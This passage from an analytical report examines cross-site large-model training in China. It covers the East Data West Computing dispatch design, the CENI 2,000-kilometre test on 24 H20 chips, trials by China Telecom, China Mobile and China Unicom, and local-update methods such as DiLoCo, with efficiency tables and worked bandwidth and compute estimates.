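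*东数西算算网协同调度业务场景白皮书* (罗, 张 and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for cross-site training, listing it as one of six uses for coordinated dispatch of computers and networks. A government institute helped write the white paper, but it does not set policy. Contributors include the State Information Center and Purple Mountain Laboratories, whose researchers also ran the 2,000-kilometer test. The intended users are small internet companies, industrial customers and research groups that want to train a model but cannot find enough free GPUs at any single data center.

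In this design, the customer submits a job and specifies the data, the number and type of accelerators, and the network speed it needs. A central dispatcher chooses the data centers and divides the work. It reserves temporary network channels to copy the data, model and software to each site, then releases those channels. Before training starts, it opens another channel for traffic between the sites and keeps it open until the run ends. Finally, it deletes the working files and sends the trained model to the customer's chosen location.

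This differs from ordinary dispatch because the channel stays open during training. In another of the six uses, "train in the west, infer in the east", the dispatcher sends a whole training job to a cheap western data center and later copies the finished model to data centers near eastern users. The sites exchange nothing while the model trains, and this use fits the hubs' original purpose better.

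罗 and colleagues base their design on a network that connects all eight hubs and several national supercomputing centers at 400 Gbit/s. Two sites with exclusive use of such a link could exchange the 200-gigabyte gradient of a 100-billion-parameter model in four seconds. At about 4,000 accelerators, with the accelerator speed and batch size assumed earlier for data parallelism, sending the gradient would take as long as computing it. The network could therefore support fairly large training jobs if one customer could reserve most of a link for weeks. The white paper covers models of up to roughly 100 billion parameters and sets a target of about 10% for communication overhead, but it describes procedures and reports no measurements.

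### The Future Network Test Facility

The best-known claim about cross-site training in China concerns a different network, the Future Network Test Facility, also called the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI). It is a research network where universities and companies can test new technology. According to *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (Jin, 2025), the government included it in a plan for major scientific facilities in 2013, nine years before East Data West Computing began. CENI passed its national inspection in Nanjing on December 3, 2025, and went into operation. Its optical lines connect 40 cities and total more than 55,000 kilometers.

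It specializes in deterministic networking, which reserves capacity for a specific data flow and controls when the network sends each of its packets onward, to keep bandwidth, delay and loss within agreed limits.

Jin watched a demonstration on two 50 Gbit/s channels between universities in Guizhou and Hubei. The deterministic channel moved data at about 50 Gbit/s and the ordinary one at 42 Gbit/s. When the team added 50 Gbit/s of competing traffic, the deterministic channel kept its speed, while the ordinary one fell below 1 Gbit/s.

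In a second demonstration, which drew more attention, the team sent 72 terabytes of radio telescope data between the same universities in 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days over the traditional internet. That is about 100 Gbit/s, which is impressive but normal for a reserved optical channel. The 699 days imply an internet connection of only about 10 Mbit/s, slower than many home connections, so the comparison mostly reflects how slow that connection was. Copying a file is also much easier than training a model across data centers, where a short interruption can leave thousands of accelerators waiting.

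Liu Yunjie, who leads the project, said that training on computing power pooled over 2,000 kilometers could reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data center with the same amount of computing power. His figure compares one job at one site with the same job spread over distance, and Jin's report does not mention how many accelerators ran it or who made them. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) nonetheless took Liu's claim to mean that the country's top computing centers could essentially operate as a unified system. The distance in its title, about 55,000 kilometers, is the length of the network's fiber.

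Liu also said that a model in the 100-billion-parameter class needs more than 500,000 training steps, each taking about 16 seconds on the facility. Without reserved capacity, competing traffic adds more than 20 seconds to each step. At these speeds, 500,000 steps take about three months with reserved capacity and about seven without it. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) repeated the 16-second figure, also without giving the number of chips. Neither report mentions a completed run of that length, so the three- and seven-month totals seem to be projections from a short test.

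### The published test on 24 chips

The 98% figure most likely comes from the test by 周 and colleagues at Purple Mountain Laboratories, published in August 2025, four months before Liu's statement. The distance and efficiency match. They also belong to the same research community in Nanjing, and Jin's report uses their phrase about chips that are few, mixed and scattered. This is an inference, because the press reports do not name the test.

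The 16-second steps must come from a different setup. The fastest step 周 and colleagues report for the same job on H20 chips alone took 60.7 seconds at a single site. Across two sites it took 68.4 seconds, and at that rate 500,000 steps would have taken 13 months. A different number of chips, a smaller batch or a different model could explain the gap. Competing traffic made both setups more than twice as slow, so they seem to have reacted similarly to congestion.

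Zhou and colleagues divided the 70 layers of their 101-billion-parameter model into six pipeline stages of four H20 chips each. The 24 chips together held a single copy of the model, so there were no gradients to average between copies. The table shows their results at one site and across two sites connected by more than 2,000 kilometers of fiber. Efficiencies given as whole percentages are calculated from their step times.

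| Run on 24 H20 chips | Sequences per step | Seconds per step | Speed relative to one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 30 | 60.7 | 100% |
| Two sites | 30 | 68.4 | 88.75% |
| Two sites, overlapping transfers with computing | 30 | 64.4 | 94.26% |
| Two sites, competing traffic, no reserved capacity | 30 | 171.1 | 35% |
| Two sites, competing traffic, reserved capacity | 30 | 70.2 | 86% |
| Two sites, link limited to 400 Mbit/s | 30 | 185.3 | 33% |
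| One site, larger batch | 128 | 210.4 | 100% |
| Two sites, larger batch | 128 | 214.8 | 97.95% |

The highest figure came from the larger batch, with no overlap between transfers and computing. Distance added 7.7 seconds to a step with 30 sequences and 4.4 seconds to a step with 128. This delay did not grow with batch size, so it made up a much smaller share of the longer step.

The larger batch also made the single site faster. A six-stage pipeline is idle for about a quarter of each step, while it fills and empties, when it processes 30 sequences in 15 microbatches, but for only about 7% with 128 sequences in 64 microbatches. The measured speed per chip rose by 23%, almost exactly the gain expected from the reduced idle time. The 98% is therefore relative to a single site that used its chips efficiently. The batch of 2.1 million tokens is within the usual range for large models.

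The 94.26% figure is less certain. For that run, the software copied results from GPU memory to ordinary memory, and a separate process sent them while the GPUs kept computing. 周 and colleagues compared this run with a single-site run that did not use this technique. If sending results during computation would also have sped up the single-site run, the true efficiency is somewhat lower. The effect is probably small, since transfers inside a data center take little time.

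The 400 Mbit/s run partly tested the dispatcher, which at first matched jobs to clusters by free GPUs alone and offered a pair with a very slow link. Once it also took the network into account, it stopped offering that pair, and the step time on the clusters it selected instead returned to 68.4 seconds. A national platform that tracks only free accelerators could have the same problem with any job it splits between sites.

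None of these runs used domestic accelerators. In another run, 周 and colleagues added a few Chinese-made chips to the H20s, but that run mainly tested whether chips from different makers can work together.

### Why 24 chips say little about 10,000

The test showed that distance alone doesn't have to slow a pipeline much. But a run on 10,000 accelerators would involve more than repeating the same job several hundred times, mainly because batch size is limited.

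The 24 chips formed one six-stage pipeline, which processed 128 sequences per step in the most efficient run. At that size, 10,000 chips would form about 417 pipelines. If each still processed 128 sequences per step, the batch would contain about 870 million tokens, while large models usually train with batches of 1 to 10 million. If the pipelines instead shared a batch of 10 million tokens, each would receive only one or two of these long sequences. That is at most one microbatch, so five of the six stages would be idle at any moment.

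Engineers avoid this at a single site by dividing the work differently, for example with shorter sequences or more chips for each layer. Each change affects how long the chips compute between messages, and therefore how much of the delay overlaps with computation. The 98% figure depended on having 64 microbatches in the pipeline, and a large run may not be able to use that many.

周 and colleagues calculate that bandwidth needs also rise in proportion to the number of pipelines. Their one pipeline sent about 0.5 Gbit/s in each direction on average, so 417 would send about 200 Gbit/s. A 400 Gbit/s line could carry that, but the traffic would come from thousands of network cards and pass through many gateways, which would have to share the load evenly. 周 and colleagues describe a method for this. Their largest job on H20s alone had only two pipelines on 32 chips. They reported that it ran but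 did not compare its speed with that of a single site.

Efficiency would also be lower on chips faster than the H20, which is slow at arithmetic. If the accelerators had computed the smaller batch twice as fast, a step would have taken about 30 seconds at one site. With the same 7.7 seconds of extra time, efficiency would have been about 80% instead of 89%.

Larger groups of accelerators also have more frequent failures. If each accelerator broke down once every five years on average, a group of 24 would have a failure about every two and a half months, and a group of 10,000 would have one every four to five hours. In synchronous training, one failure stops all the other accelerators until engineers replace the part or the software restarts from a saved copy. The official target of 30 stable days on 10,000 accelerators suggests that avoiding interruptions is difficult even without a long-distance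 link, which can also fail.

### Two technical routes

周 and colleagues expect pooling to serve ordinary companies rather than the builders of the largest models, so they distinguish two technical routes. One extends a dedicated cluster to a few more buildings, and the other pools whatever capacity is available on the national network.

| | Extending a dedicated cluster | Pooling through the network |
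|---|---|---|
| Typical job | Training a general-purpose model from scratch on 10,000 or more accelerators | Adapting an existing model to a company's data on a few dozen accelerators |
| Sites | Up to three, chosen in advance, with one owner and preferably in one city | Any sites with room, in any region and under any owner |
| Network | Direct fiber or fixed optical channels between the sites | A routed network that reaches every site and can reserve capacity |
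| Scheduling | One system controls all servers directly | A central dispatcher works with each owner's own system |
| Training software | The same as at one site, if possible | Changed to send less data between sites |

The reasons for the first route are partly commercial. 周 and colleagues compare it to real estate, since a developer of a general-purpose model signs a large contract and then occupies the machines for years. The developer often understands the equipment better than the seller, and a standard platform would only slow down its training. A developer that had to connect two buildings might still use the state's fiber.

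The second route depends on idle chips. 周 and colleagues argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek left many chips idle when it released its models for free in early 2025. Most competitors then gave up training general-purpose models, and the capacity they had rented needed new customers. Meanwhile, ordinary companies could adapt DeepSeek's models on chips rented for a few days.

That supply may since have shrunk. China's AI models were processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, over 1,000 times as many as two years earlier, according to Science and Technology Daily. Running models for users can occupy the same accelerators that pooled training would need, and it requires no link between sites. If that work now fills the scattered data centers, a dispatcher will have fewer free chips to combine, however well the network performs.

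## What have Chinese telecom operators shown over long-distance fiber?

In 2024, the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead wrote on X that China was the first country to train a single generative AI model across several data centers. *China makes AI breakthrough, reportedly trains generative AI model* (Morales) reports that Moorhead heard this in a conversation about a confidential meeting, which was probably about something else. Moorhead named no model, operator or chips, so the claim cannot be matched to any known run. China was probably not the first, because Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across data centers. *中国移动云智算新一代网络基础设施白皮书* (徐, 范 and 姚, 2025), a white paper from the operator China Mobile, cites Google's run as a sign of growing demand for long-distance optical links.

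China's three large state-owned operators, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, have published more specific results. 周 and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that all three had run trials over distances from tens of kilometers within a city to about a thousand kilometers between regions. They also wrote that engineers had set up most of the industry's runs by hand. They complained that the operators disclosed few details, and the gaps in this table support that complaint.

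| Trial | Fiber distance | Accelerators | Model parameters | Method | Link | Speed relative to one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, Tianjin area | 120 km | 1,024, maker not named | 175 billion | Pipeline and data parallelism | 800 Gbit/s per channel, total not given | Over 95% |
| China Telecom, Tianjin and Beijing | 500 km | 1,024, maker not named | 177 billion | Pipeline and data parallelism | 3.2 Tbit/s | 97–99% |
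| China Mobile, Wuhan | 240 km | 64, maker not named | Hundreds of billions | Pipeline parallelism | 800 Gbit/s | Over 99% |
| China Unicom, four locations | Thousands of km | Three types, number not given | 10 billion and 100 billion | Not given | Not given | 90% and 85% |
| GeoPipe, three sites (university-led) | 120 km | 64 Huawei Ascend 910B | 13 billion and 72 billion | Pipeline parallelism | 3.2 Tbit/s in total | Not given |

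### China Telecom over 120 kilometers

In its shorter trial, China Telecom used the design of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Pipeline and data parallelism both ran at more than 95% of single-site speed, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. The signal covered 120 kilometers by looping several times through ordinary fiber already in the ground between two data centers in the Tianjin area, Wuqing and Runze. China Telecom did not report how it divided the accelerators between the sites, how large the batches were or how long the run lasted.

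China Telecom reported what happens when part of the link fails, which few other cross-site tests have covered. Each channel, a separate color of light in the fiber, carried 800 Gbit/s. Losing one could cut training speed by more than 40%, probably because the accelerators whose data used that channel fell behind and the others had to wait. An interruption of more than 100 milliseconds could badly slow or stop the run. The company therefore used optical switches that move the traffic to another route within 50 milliseconds.

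GMT8 Press reported in *China Telecom and Huawei completed multi-node MESHing of WSON optical network* (2026) that the two companies later achieved the same 50-millisecond recovery in a mesh, a network with several possible routes between nodes. They tested the optical network and did not do a new training run.

### The paper by China Telecom and Huawei

In July 2026, researchers from the two companies published *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training with 1,024 GPUs in two data centers 120 kilometers apart. They combine three techniques.

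The first is an improved version of halving and doubling, a method of averaging gradients through exchanges between pairs of accelerators. Each accelerator exchanges half of its gradient with one partner, then a quarter with another, and so on, until it holds the complete sum for one small piece. The accelerators then repeat the exchanges in reverse order until each has all the sums.

The order of partners matters when some are at another site. With eight accelerators, four at each site, if the long-distance exchange comes first, each accelerator sends half a gradient across the link, and another half at the end of the reverse pass. Each site therefore sends four full gradients. If the long-distance exchange comes last, when the pieces are smallest, each accelerator sends an eighth of a gradient in each pass, and each site sends only one full gradient. Lei and colleagues write that their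 version controls traffic within the data center, which suggests that they keep as much as possible off the long link. An earlier China Telecom and Huawei proposal, *Framework of Distributed AIDC Network* (Li, Ji and Zhu, 2024), had the same aim.

The second technique adjusts the traffic of individual servers. When a switch becomes congested, data centers usually pause a whole queue, which also delays data that did not cause the congestion. Slowing only the servers responsible avoids this, and Li and colleagues proposed doing so at the first switch the data reaches. The third technique, Fast Flow Pipeline, lets critical packets go ahead of others.

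With all three techniques, Lei and colleagues limited the loss from distance to 3%, less than with methods not designed for long links. In their abstract, they describe this as a loss in "long-haul transmission performance", which could mean either training speed or network throughput. If it means training speed, efficiency was 97%, consistent with the announced "over 95%".

The paper probably describes the same trial, or at least the same equipment. The operator, distance and number of accelerators match, and the journal received the manuscript in June 2025. But the announcement mentions loops, while the paper describes the data centers as 120 kilometers apart. If the trial is the same, 120 kilometers is the length of the fiber and the buildings are closer together. The two publications should therefore not count as independent confirmation of each other.

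### The 500-kilometer loop

China Telecom then trained a 177-billion-parameter model over 500 kilometers of installed fiber, again using 1,024 accelerators. Efficiency was 97 to 99%, depending on the model and how the accelerators exchanged data, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. The company called this a pilot commercial deployment but named no customer.

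The fiber ran in a loop between Wuqing in Tianjin and Yinghai in Beijing. These places are less than 100 kilometers apart, so most of the 500 kilometers came from sending the signal back and forth. A loop is a good test of the transmission itself because the light takes the full 2.5 milliseconds to arrive, and it weakens and picks up noise as it would on a direct route. The network cards also have to handle the same delay.

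But a loop test provides little evidence about running distant data centers together, because engineers can reach all the equipment within a couple of hours, and the machines may share the same power supply, software and staff. A real 500-kilometer route would also pass through more regions, each with its own maintenance work and other customers' traffic. China Telecom did test automatic recovery, with software that located faults within seconds and resumed training within minutes from saved copies of the model.

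The machines on one side could send 102.4 Tbit/s, but the link carried only 3.2 Tbit/s, an oversubscription ratio of 32 to 1. The sending capacity equals 512 ports of 200 Gbit/s, so China Telecom probably placed half of the accelerators on each side. If all the machines on one side sent at full speed, the excess would fill a gigabyte of buffer memory in less than a tenth of a millisecond. A warning from the far end would take 2.5 milliseconds to arrive, so the sending side has to limit its own traffic.

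Even so, 3.2 Tbit/s is plenty for 1,024 accelerators. With data parallelism and 16-bit gradients, each side sends 354 gigabytes per step, which takes 0.9 seconds. Computing one step takes 29 seconds at the accelerator speed and batch size assumed earlier (150 trillion operations per second and 4.2 million tokens). The run would therefore reach 97% of single-site speed even if the accelerators sat idle during the transfer. This makes China Telecom's figures believable without any unusual technique, provided the link runs close to its full rate, which the tests on the Shenzhen–Zhongwei line showed is hard to achieve.

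The trial was also at the demanding end of China Telecom's own plans. *算力城域网白皮书（2025版）* (朱, 胡 and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by China Telecom and Huawei, set a target of less than 5% loss for training across clusters 100 to 500 kilometers apart, at ratios from 4:1 to 32:1.

The same white paper reports tests on working networks in Shanghai, Zhejiang and Guangdong, with less than 3% loss. None of them split model training between sites. In the training tests, a customer's data was stored in one place and the accelerators were up to about 100 kilometers away, so only training data crossed the link, not gradients or layer outputs. The other tests covered data uploads and running finished models.

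### China Mobile and China Unicom

China Mobile's trial with Huawei was much smaller and had a different purpose. It connected 16 GPUs on the customer's side to 48 in China Mobile's Wuhan data center over 240 kilometers of optical network. In this design, the customer's machines process the private training data and send only intermediate results to the operator. The two groups of GPUs trained at over 99% of the speed of a single cluster, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Mobile completes first test of remote storage and computing via HIC-OTN*.

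China Mobile said only that the model had hundreds of billions of parameters. It was probably near the bottom of that range. If each of the 64 GPUs had 64 gigabytes of memory, together they could hold about 250 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, with no room for intermediate results. China Mobile also didn't say who made the chips, what the batch size was, or whether the 240 kilometers was a loop.

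The one new feature of the optical equipment was its backup switching, which China Mobile reported caused no interruption and no lost packets. On an ordinary optical network, switching to a backup interrupts traffic for about 50 milliseconds and loses packets. Avoiding this would matter more in a long training run than the last percentage point of speed.

In March 2026, China Mobile presented a system for connecting distant AI data centers and a prototype router with a throughput of 115.2 Tbit/s (GMT8 Press, *China Mobile releases original smart interconnected technology*, 2026). The system, developed with the equipment maker ZTE, spreads packets over several routes and sends fast congestion warnings. The two companies verified it on 800 Gbit/s equipment, but their announcement, reprinted in Pipeline as *China Mobile and ZTE Jointly Launch Scale-Across Solution*, does not specify the distance,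 accelerators, model or training speed. This is evidence of better network equipment, and trials at the national computing hubs are still to come. China Mobile also took part in DiLoCoX, a local-update method that works with much slower links.

China Unicom has reported the longest operator trial but the fewest details. It trained models across four locations spanning thousands of kilometers, using three types of accelerators. Efficiency was 90% for a model with 10 billion parameters and 85% for one with 100 billion, according to Daily News' *China Unicom Reaches 45 EFLOPS in AI Computing, Plans 17.5B Yuan Investment*, a short digest on the company's 2026 spending plans. The digest omits the names and number of the chips, the training method, the links and the basis for the percentages.

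This is weak evidence for any conclusion, although the lower figures are plausible for mixed chips over such distances. A larger model should not by itself make the link a greater burden, since the accelerators also compute for longer. The drop from 90% to 85% may therefore have occurred because a large model is hard to divide evenly among unequal chips. China Unicom and China Telecom also took part in a 1,500-kilometer run that Shanghai AI Laboratory led on mixed chips.

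### GeoPipe on Huawei's accelerators

The clearest test on Chinese chips came from a university. Dai and colleagues tested GeoPipe, the pipeline schedule that cut idle time by up to 79%, on eight servers with eight Ascend 910B chips each. They kept tensor parallelism inside each server and gave each server one of eight pipeline stages. The 64 chips held a single copy of the model, so only pipeline traffic crossed between the three sites.

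GeoPipe hides transfers by running extra forward passes before the first backward pass:

hidden transfer time = extra forward passes × (forward time + backward time) / 2

If a forward pass takes 100 milliseconds and a backward pass takes 200, each extra forward pass hides 150 milliseconds of communication time. That is far longer than light needs to travel 120 kilometers, so the method was useful mainly because the researchers deliberately restricted the bandwidth between sites. Each chip's 64 gigabytes of memory limits the number of extra passes.

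To test whether the link lost data when congested, the researchers also cut a switch port's speed from 400 to 200 Gbit/s while data was flowing. With flow control on, throughput stayed steady and the network cards did not resend any packets.

GeoPipe shows that Huawei's chips and training software can train one model across sites with few changes. But it doesn't include a single-site comparison, so it doesn't provide the efficiency figure needed to estimate the value of pooling the chips.

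### Chips, duration and scale

None of the operators named the maker of its accelerators. English-language announcements from China often use "GPU" for any AI chip, so the word doesn't identify the maker. Domestic accelerators are plausible because China Telecom has trained its own language models on Ascend chips and worked with Huawei on these networks. The apparent port speed of 200 Gbit/s also matches the Ascend 910B servers in GeoPipe, but many Nvidia servers have ports of that speed too. The 2,000-kilometer test in Nanjing, the best documented long-distance test, used Nvidia's H20 for all its efficiency figures. The high efficiencies in this set are therefore evidence about Chinese networks, but not yet about Chinese accelerators.

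None of the operators announced a finished model either, and their trials were almost certainly short speed measurements. At 150 trillion operations per second each, 1,024 accelerators would need about 24 days to train the 177-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, the amount used for the original GPT-3. Training it on a more modern amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, would take over nine months. At the same speed and ratio, the 64 GPUs in China Mobile's trial would need about four years to train a 100-billion-parameter model.

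A short measurement is still useful, because synchronous training across sites produces the same model as training at one site. But it cannot show how often a long link would interrupt a months-long run.

No trial in this set used more than 1,024 accelerators, about a third of the number in Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn. If each accelerator peaks at 300 trillion operations per second, 1,024 of them provide about 300 PFLOPS. 朱 and colleagues classify centers of 100 to 300 PFLOPS as small and estimate that such centers make up more than 70% of China's AI computing centers. China Telecom has therefore shown that two sites with the combined capacity of one small center can work together over long-distance fiber, but joining large centers is harder.

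If the 500-kilometer trial had used ten times as many accelerators with the same batch and the same 3.2 Tbit/s link, each step would have needed only 2.9 seconds of computing but still 0.9 seconds for the transfer. Without overlap between computing and transfer, efficiency would have fallen from 97% to about 77%. Keeping it at 97% would have required ten times the link capacity, 32 Tbit/s, or 40 channels of 800 Gbit/s.

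One fiber could carry that much in principle. 徐 and colleagues report that China Mobile and others have been testing systems with 80 such channels over long distances, but consider 800 Gbit/s largely mature only at short and medium range. Overlapping the transfers with computing would reduce the number of channels needed. An operator could therefore probably connect two sites with about 5,000 accelerators each, but it would have to commit a large part of a fiber's capacity to one customer.

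### What the percentages compare

Cross-site efficiency is higher when the accelerators are slower, as the Nanjing test on H20s illustrated. In the 500-kilometer example, accelerators that sustained 75 trillion operations per second would reach 98.5% efficiency. On the same network, accelerators that sustained 300 trillion would reach only 94%, but they would train the model almost four times as fast.

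An operator can therefore keep a high percentage of its single-site speed over distance and still use its chips poorly. Suppose one operator reaches 25% of its accelerators' peak speed at a single site and keeps 98% of that over distance. It ends up with 24.5% of peak speed, while an operator that reaches 40% and keeps 90% ends up with 36%. Nvidia published its utilization at one site and at two, which makes such a comparison possible, but the Chinese operators' announcements give only the ratio.

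The baseline is even less clear when a trial mixes chip types, as China Unicom's did. The company could have compared its run with the same mixture at one site, with the sum of what each type achieves alone, or with the fastest type. A mixture at one site is already slow if fast chips wait for slower ones, so 85% of that speed would be a much weaker result than 85% of the sum.

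## Can sites train together while exchanging data only occasionally?

Yes, this works at least for a few sites and for models of up to about 10 billion parameters. Making up for any loss in quality takes between zero and about a third more computing. In local-update training, sites exchange data only occasionally, unlike in most of the operators' trials. This reduces traffic so much that an ordinary leased line can replace a terabit link. But the distance between sites then affects the model's quality as well as its training speed.

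### One round of DiLoCo

The best-known local-update method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the procedure. A round begins with the same parameters θ at all M sites. Each site takes H ordinary training steps on its own text, and the copies drift apart. Each site m then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the sites average the results over the link between them:

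Δₘ = θ(old) − θₘ(after H steps)

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

A second update rule, the outer optimizer, changes the shared model using Δ in place of a gradient. Each site then copies the new model and starts the next round.

The simplest outer optimizer just subtracts Δ from the old parameters, which gives the plain average of the sites' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, a running sum v of past differences, so changes that recur from round to round become larger:

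v(new) = 0.9 × v(old) + Δ

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (Δ + 0.9 × v(new))

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and ends the first round at 0.44 at one site and 0.48 at the other. The differences are 0.06 and 0.02, so their average, Δ, is 0.04. Plain averaging gives 0.46. With an outer step size η of 0.7, the momentum rule gives 0.447. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum gives much better models than plain averaging. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which tested training on the same text several times, found that DiLoCo also consistently beat averaging but did not consistently beat ordinary training.

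The differences take up as much space as a gradient, but the sites exchange them only once every H steps, so traffic falls by a factor of H. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model on 10,000 accelerators, each of the two sites sends 200 gigabytes every 1.7 seconds in synchronous training, or about 940 Gbit/s. With H = 30, each site sends that amount every 51 seconds, an average of 31 Gbit/s.

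### What rare merging costs in quality

Charles and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, using up to eight copies of each model and merging the copies every 30 steps. Each copy stands for one site. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than in ordinary training on the same amount of text.

| Parameters | One site with outer optimizer | Two sites | Four sites | Eight sites |
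|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of sites and shrinks as models get larger. With four sites, though, it stayed at about 0.3% from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters. That may be because Charles and colleagues carefully tuned the settings only for models up to 2.4 billion parameters and used predicted settings for larger ones.

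These small percentages matter because lowering loss even slightly takes much more computing. In the study's fit for ordinary training, loss is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 0.095. The amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, so computing grows with the square of model size. Lowering the loss by 1% therefore takes about 23% more computing.

The fairest baseline is a single site that also uses the outer optimizer, since the optimizer helps even at one site. Compared with that baseline, training a model with 10 billion parameters takes no extra computing across two sites and about 11% more across four. Training a model with 2.4 billion parameters across eight sites takes about 36% more. For much larger models, closing the same gap in loss could take more extra computing, because loss probably falls more slowly as computing increases.

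Longer rounds also raise the loss. Charles and colleagues found, with H up to 300, that infrequent merging raised the loss less in larger models. He, Zhuang and Wu (2024) found in *Exploring Scaling Laws for Local SGD in Large Language Model Training* that loss rose linearly with the number of local steps, up to about 1,000. When the copies trained alone for 6,000 steps, the loss jumped after every merge and then recovered.

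Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, appears to work even better. Douillard and colleagues trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, dividing the accelerators into eight groups that trained separately. The models matched ordinarily trained ones on text and image benchmarks. With 16 groups, a 2-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse, mainly on images.

But benchmark scores are a coarse measure of how much quality is lost. In the same study, training an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text raised its average text score from 55.1 to 61.8. At that rate, a quarter more training adds only about 0.65 points. Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.7 points lower than ordinary training in the shortest run and 0.4 points higher in the longest, on 1.3 trillion tokens. The trend with longer training is encouraging, but the method could match ordinary training's scores and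 still waste 10 or 20% of the training.

Training with only occasional exchanges is harder in short runs. *AutoLoCo* (2026) tested DiLoCo by fine-tuning an existing model on chat conversations. With eight workers, DiLoCo's test loss was about 4% higher than that of ordinary training. A variant that adjusts when it merges nearly closed this gap, with 49 merges instead of 65. The companies that 周 and colleagues expect to use pooling would mostly be fine-tuning, so they may lose more quality than a laboratory that trains a model from scratch for months.

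### More sites, larger batches

Adding sites tends to enlarge the total batch. If each site needs 4 million tokens per step to keep its accelerators busy, eight sites need a total batch of 32 million tokens.

Increasing the batch size eventually stops helping because a gradient is an estimate from a sample of text. As in an opinion poll, a sample four times as large only halves the random error. Once the error is small, adding text to the batch hardly changes the direction of the step. It still reduces the number of steps the run can take with its text, which leaves fewer opportunities to correct earlier steps.

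Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates large batches better than ordinary training does, even with a single site. But the best total batch size grew only with about the 0.34th power of the number of sites. Going from one site to eight therefore roughly doubles the best total batch size, so each site's share falls to about a quarter of the best single-site batch.

An operator with eight sites can then either cut each site's batch to a quarter or keep the large batch and accept a worse model for the same amount of text. Smaller batches make it harder to keep thousands of accelerators busy. They also shorten each step, so the sites need either four times the bandwidth or longer rounds.

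In *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), a 150-million-parameter model trained by eight workers caught up with a strong ordinary training run only at the end, after 88,000 steps. Adding workers improved the final model but did not speed up early learning as a larger batch would in ordinary training.

### Sending the model in pieces and in fewer bits

Plain DiLoCo lowers the total traffic but not the peak, because the sites exchange the whole model at once while their accelerators wait. On a 100 Gbit/s line, the 200-gigabyte exchange takes 16 seconds after every 51 seconds of computing, so the accelerators work only 76% of the time.

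Charles and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth it would take to train Llama 3 405B across sites. To keep the accelerators computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed 324 Gbit/s, while merging the sites' models every 100 steps needed 34 Gbit/s. Exchanging data a hundredth as often therefore cut the required bandwidth only about tenfold.

He and colleagues estimated that two clusters of 1,024 GPUs would need at least 8 Gbit/s of network bandwidth, and eight would need 40 Gbit/s. At those speeds, by their formula, GPUs that each sustain 150 trillion operations per second would compute only 71 to 78% of the time, even with 64 to 128 steps between merges. They saw severe limits at the scale of 10,000 GPUs, partly because the method could not communicate and compute at the same time.

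Streaming DiLoCo removed that obstacle. It divides the model into fragments and merges them one at a time, each once every H steps. In the example, with 30 fragments of 6.7 gigabytes each, the sites would send one fragment per step, which takes about half a second of each 1.7-second step on the 100 Gbit/s line. The accelerators keep training in the meantime and insert the merged fragment a step or two later. This delay has little effect on quality.

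Sites can also send each number in fewer bits. Douillard and colleagues cut the differences from 16 bits to 4 in a 2-billion-parameter model, and the loss rose by only 0.09%. At 2 bits it rose by 32%, so simple rounding can't go much below 4 bits. Four-bit streaming would reduce the example's traffic to about 8 Gbit/s, less than a hundredth of what synchronous training needs. Even with 100,000 accelerators and the same batch, one 100 Gbit/s line would be enough.

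Streaming still makes every site wait for the slowest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* argues that DiLoCo's merges use a lot of bandwidth and are easily disrupted by slow or failed workers. It proposes an approximate merge that runs partly in the background.

Decoupled DiLoCo lets each group of accelerators train at its own pace and send fragments of its model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived after a short grace period. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. If one group fails, the others continue, and the failed group later copies the current model from a working one.

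In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, training with the chips split into eight groups completed 88% of the work possible without failures. Ordinary training completed 58%, even though it could continue with fewer chips after a failure.

This flexibility suits chips that are idle only some of the time. Douillard and colleagues started with four groups and added as many as twelve more for half of the total computing, to imitate chips becoming free each night. Training took 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for ordinary training with the same extra chips, and benchmark scores did not get worse.

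The group also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight sets of accelerators across the United States. These were in four regions connected at only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Training steps took about as long as in a single data center, while ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. Douillard and colleagues call that comparison somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large run with ordinary data parallelism would reserve more bandwidth.

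### DiLoCoX and its 107 billion parameters

China Mobile's software subsidiary in Suzhou and Zero Gravity Labs tried local updates on a much larger model. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a slightly shortened, 107-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen1.5 on 160 of Nvidia's A800 GPUs. They used software to limit the links to 1 Gbit/s, so the test imitated a slow network but not a long distance.

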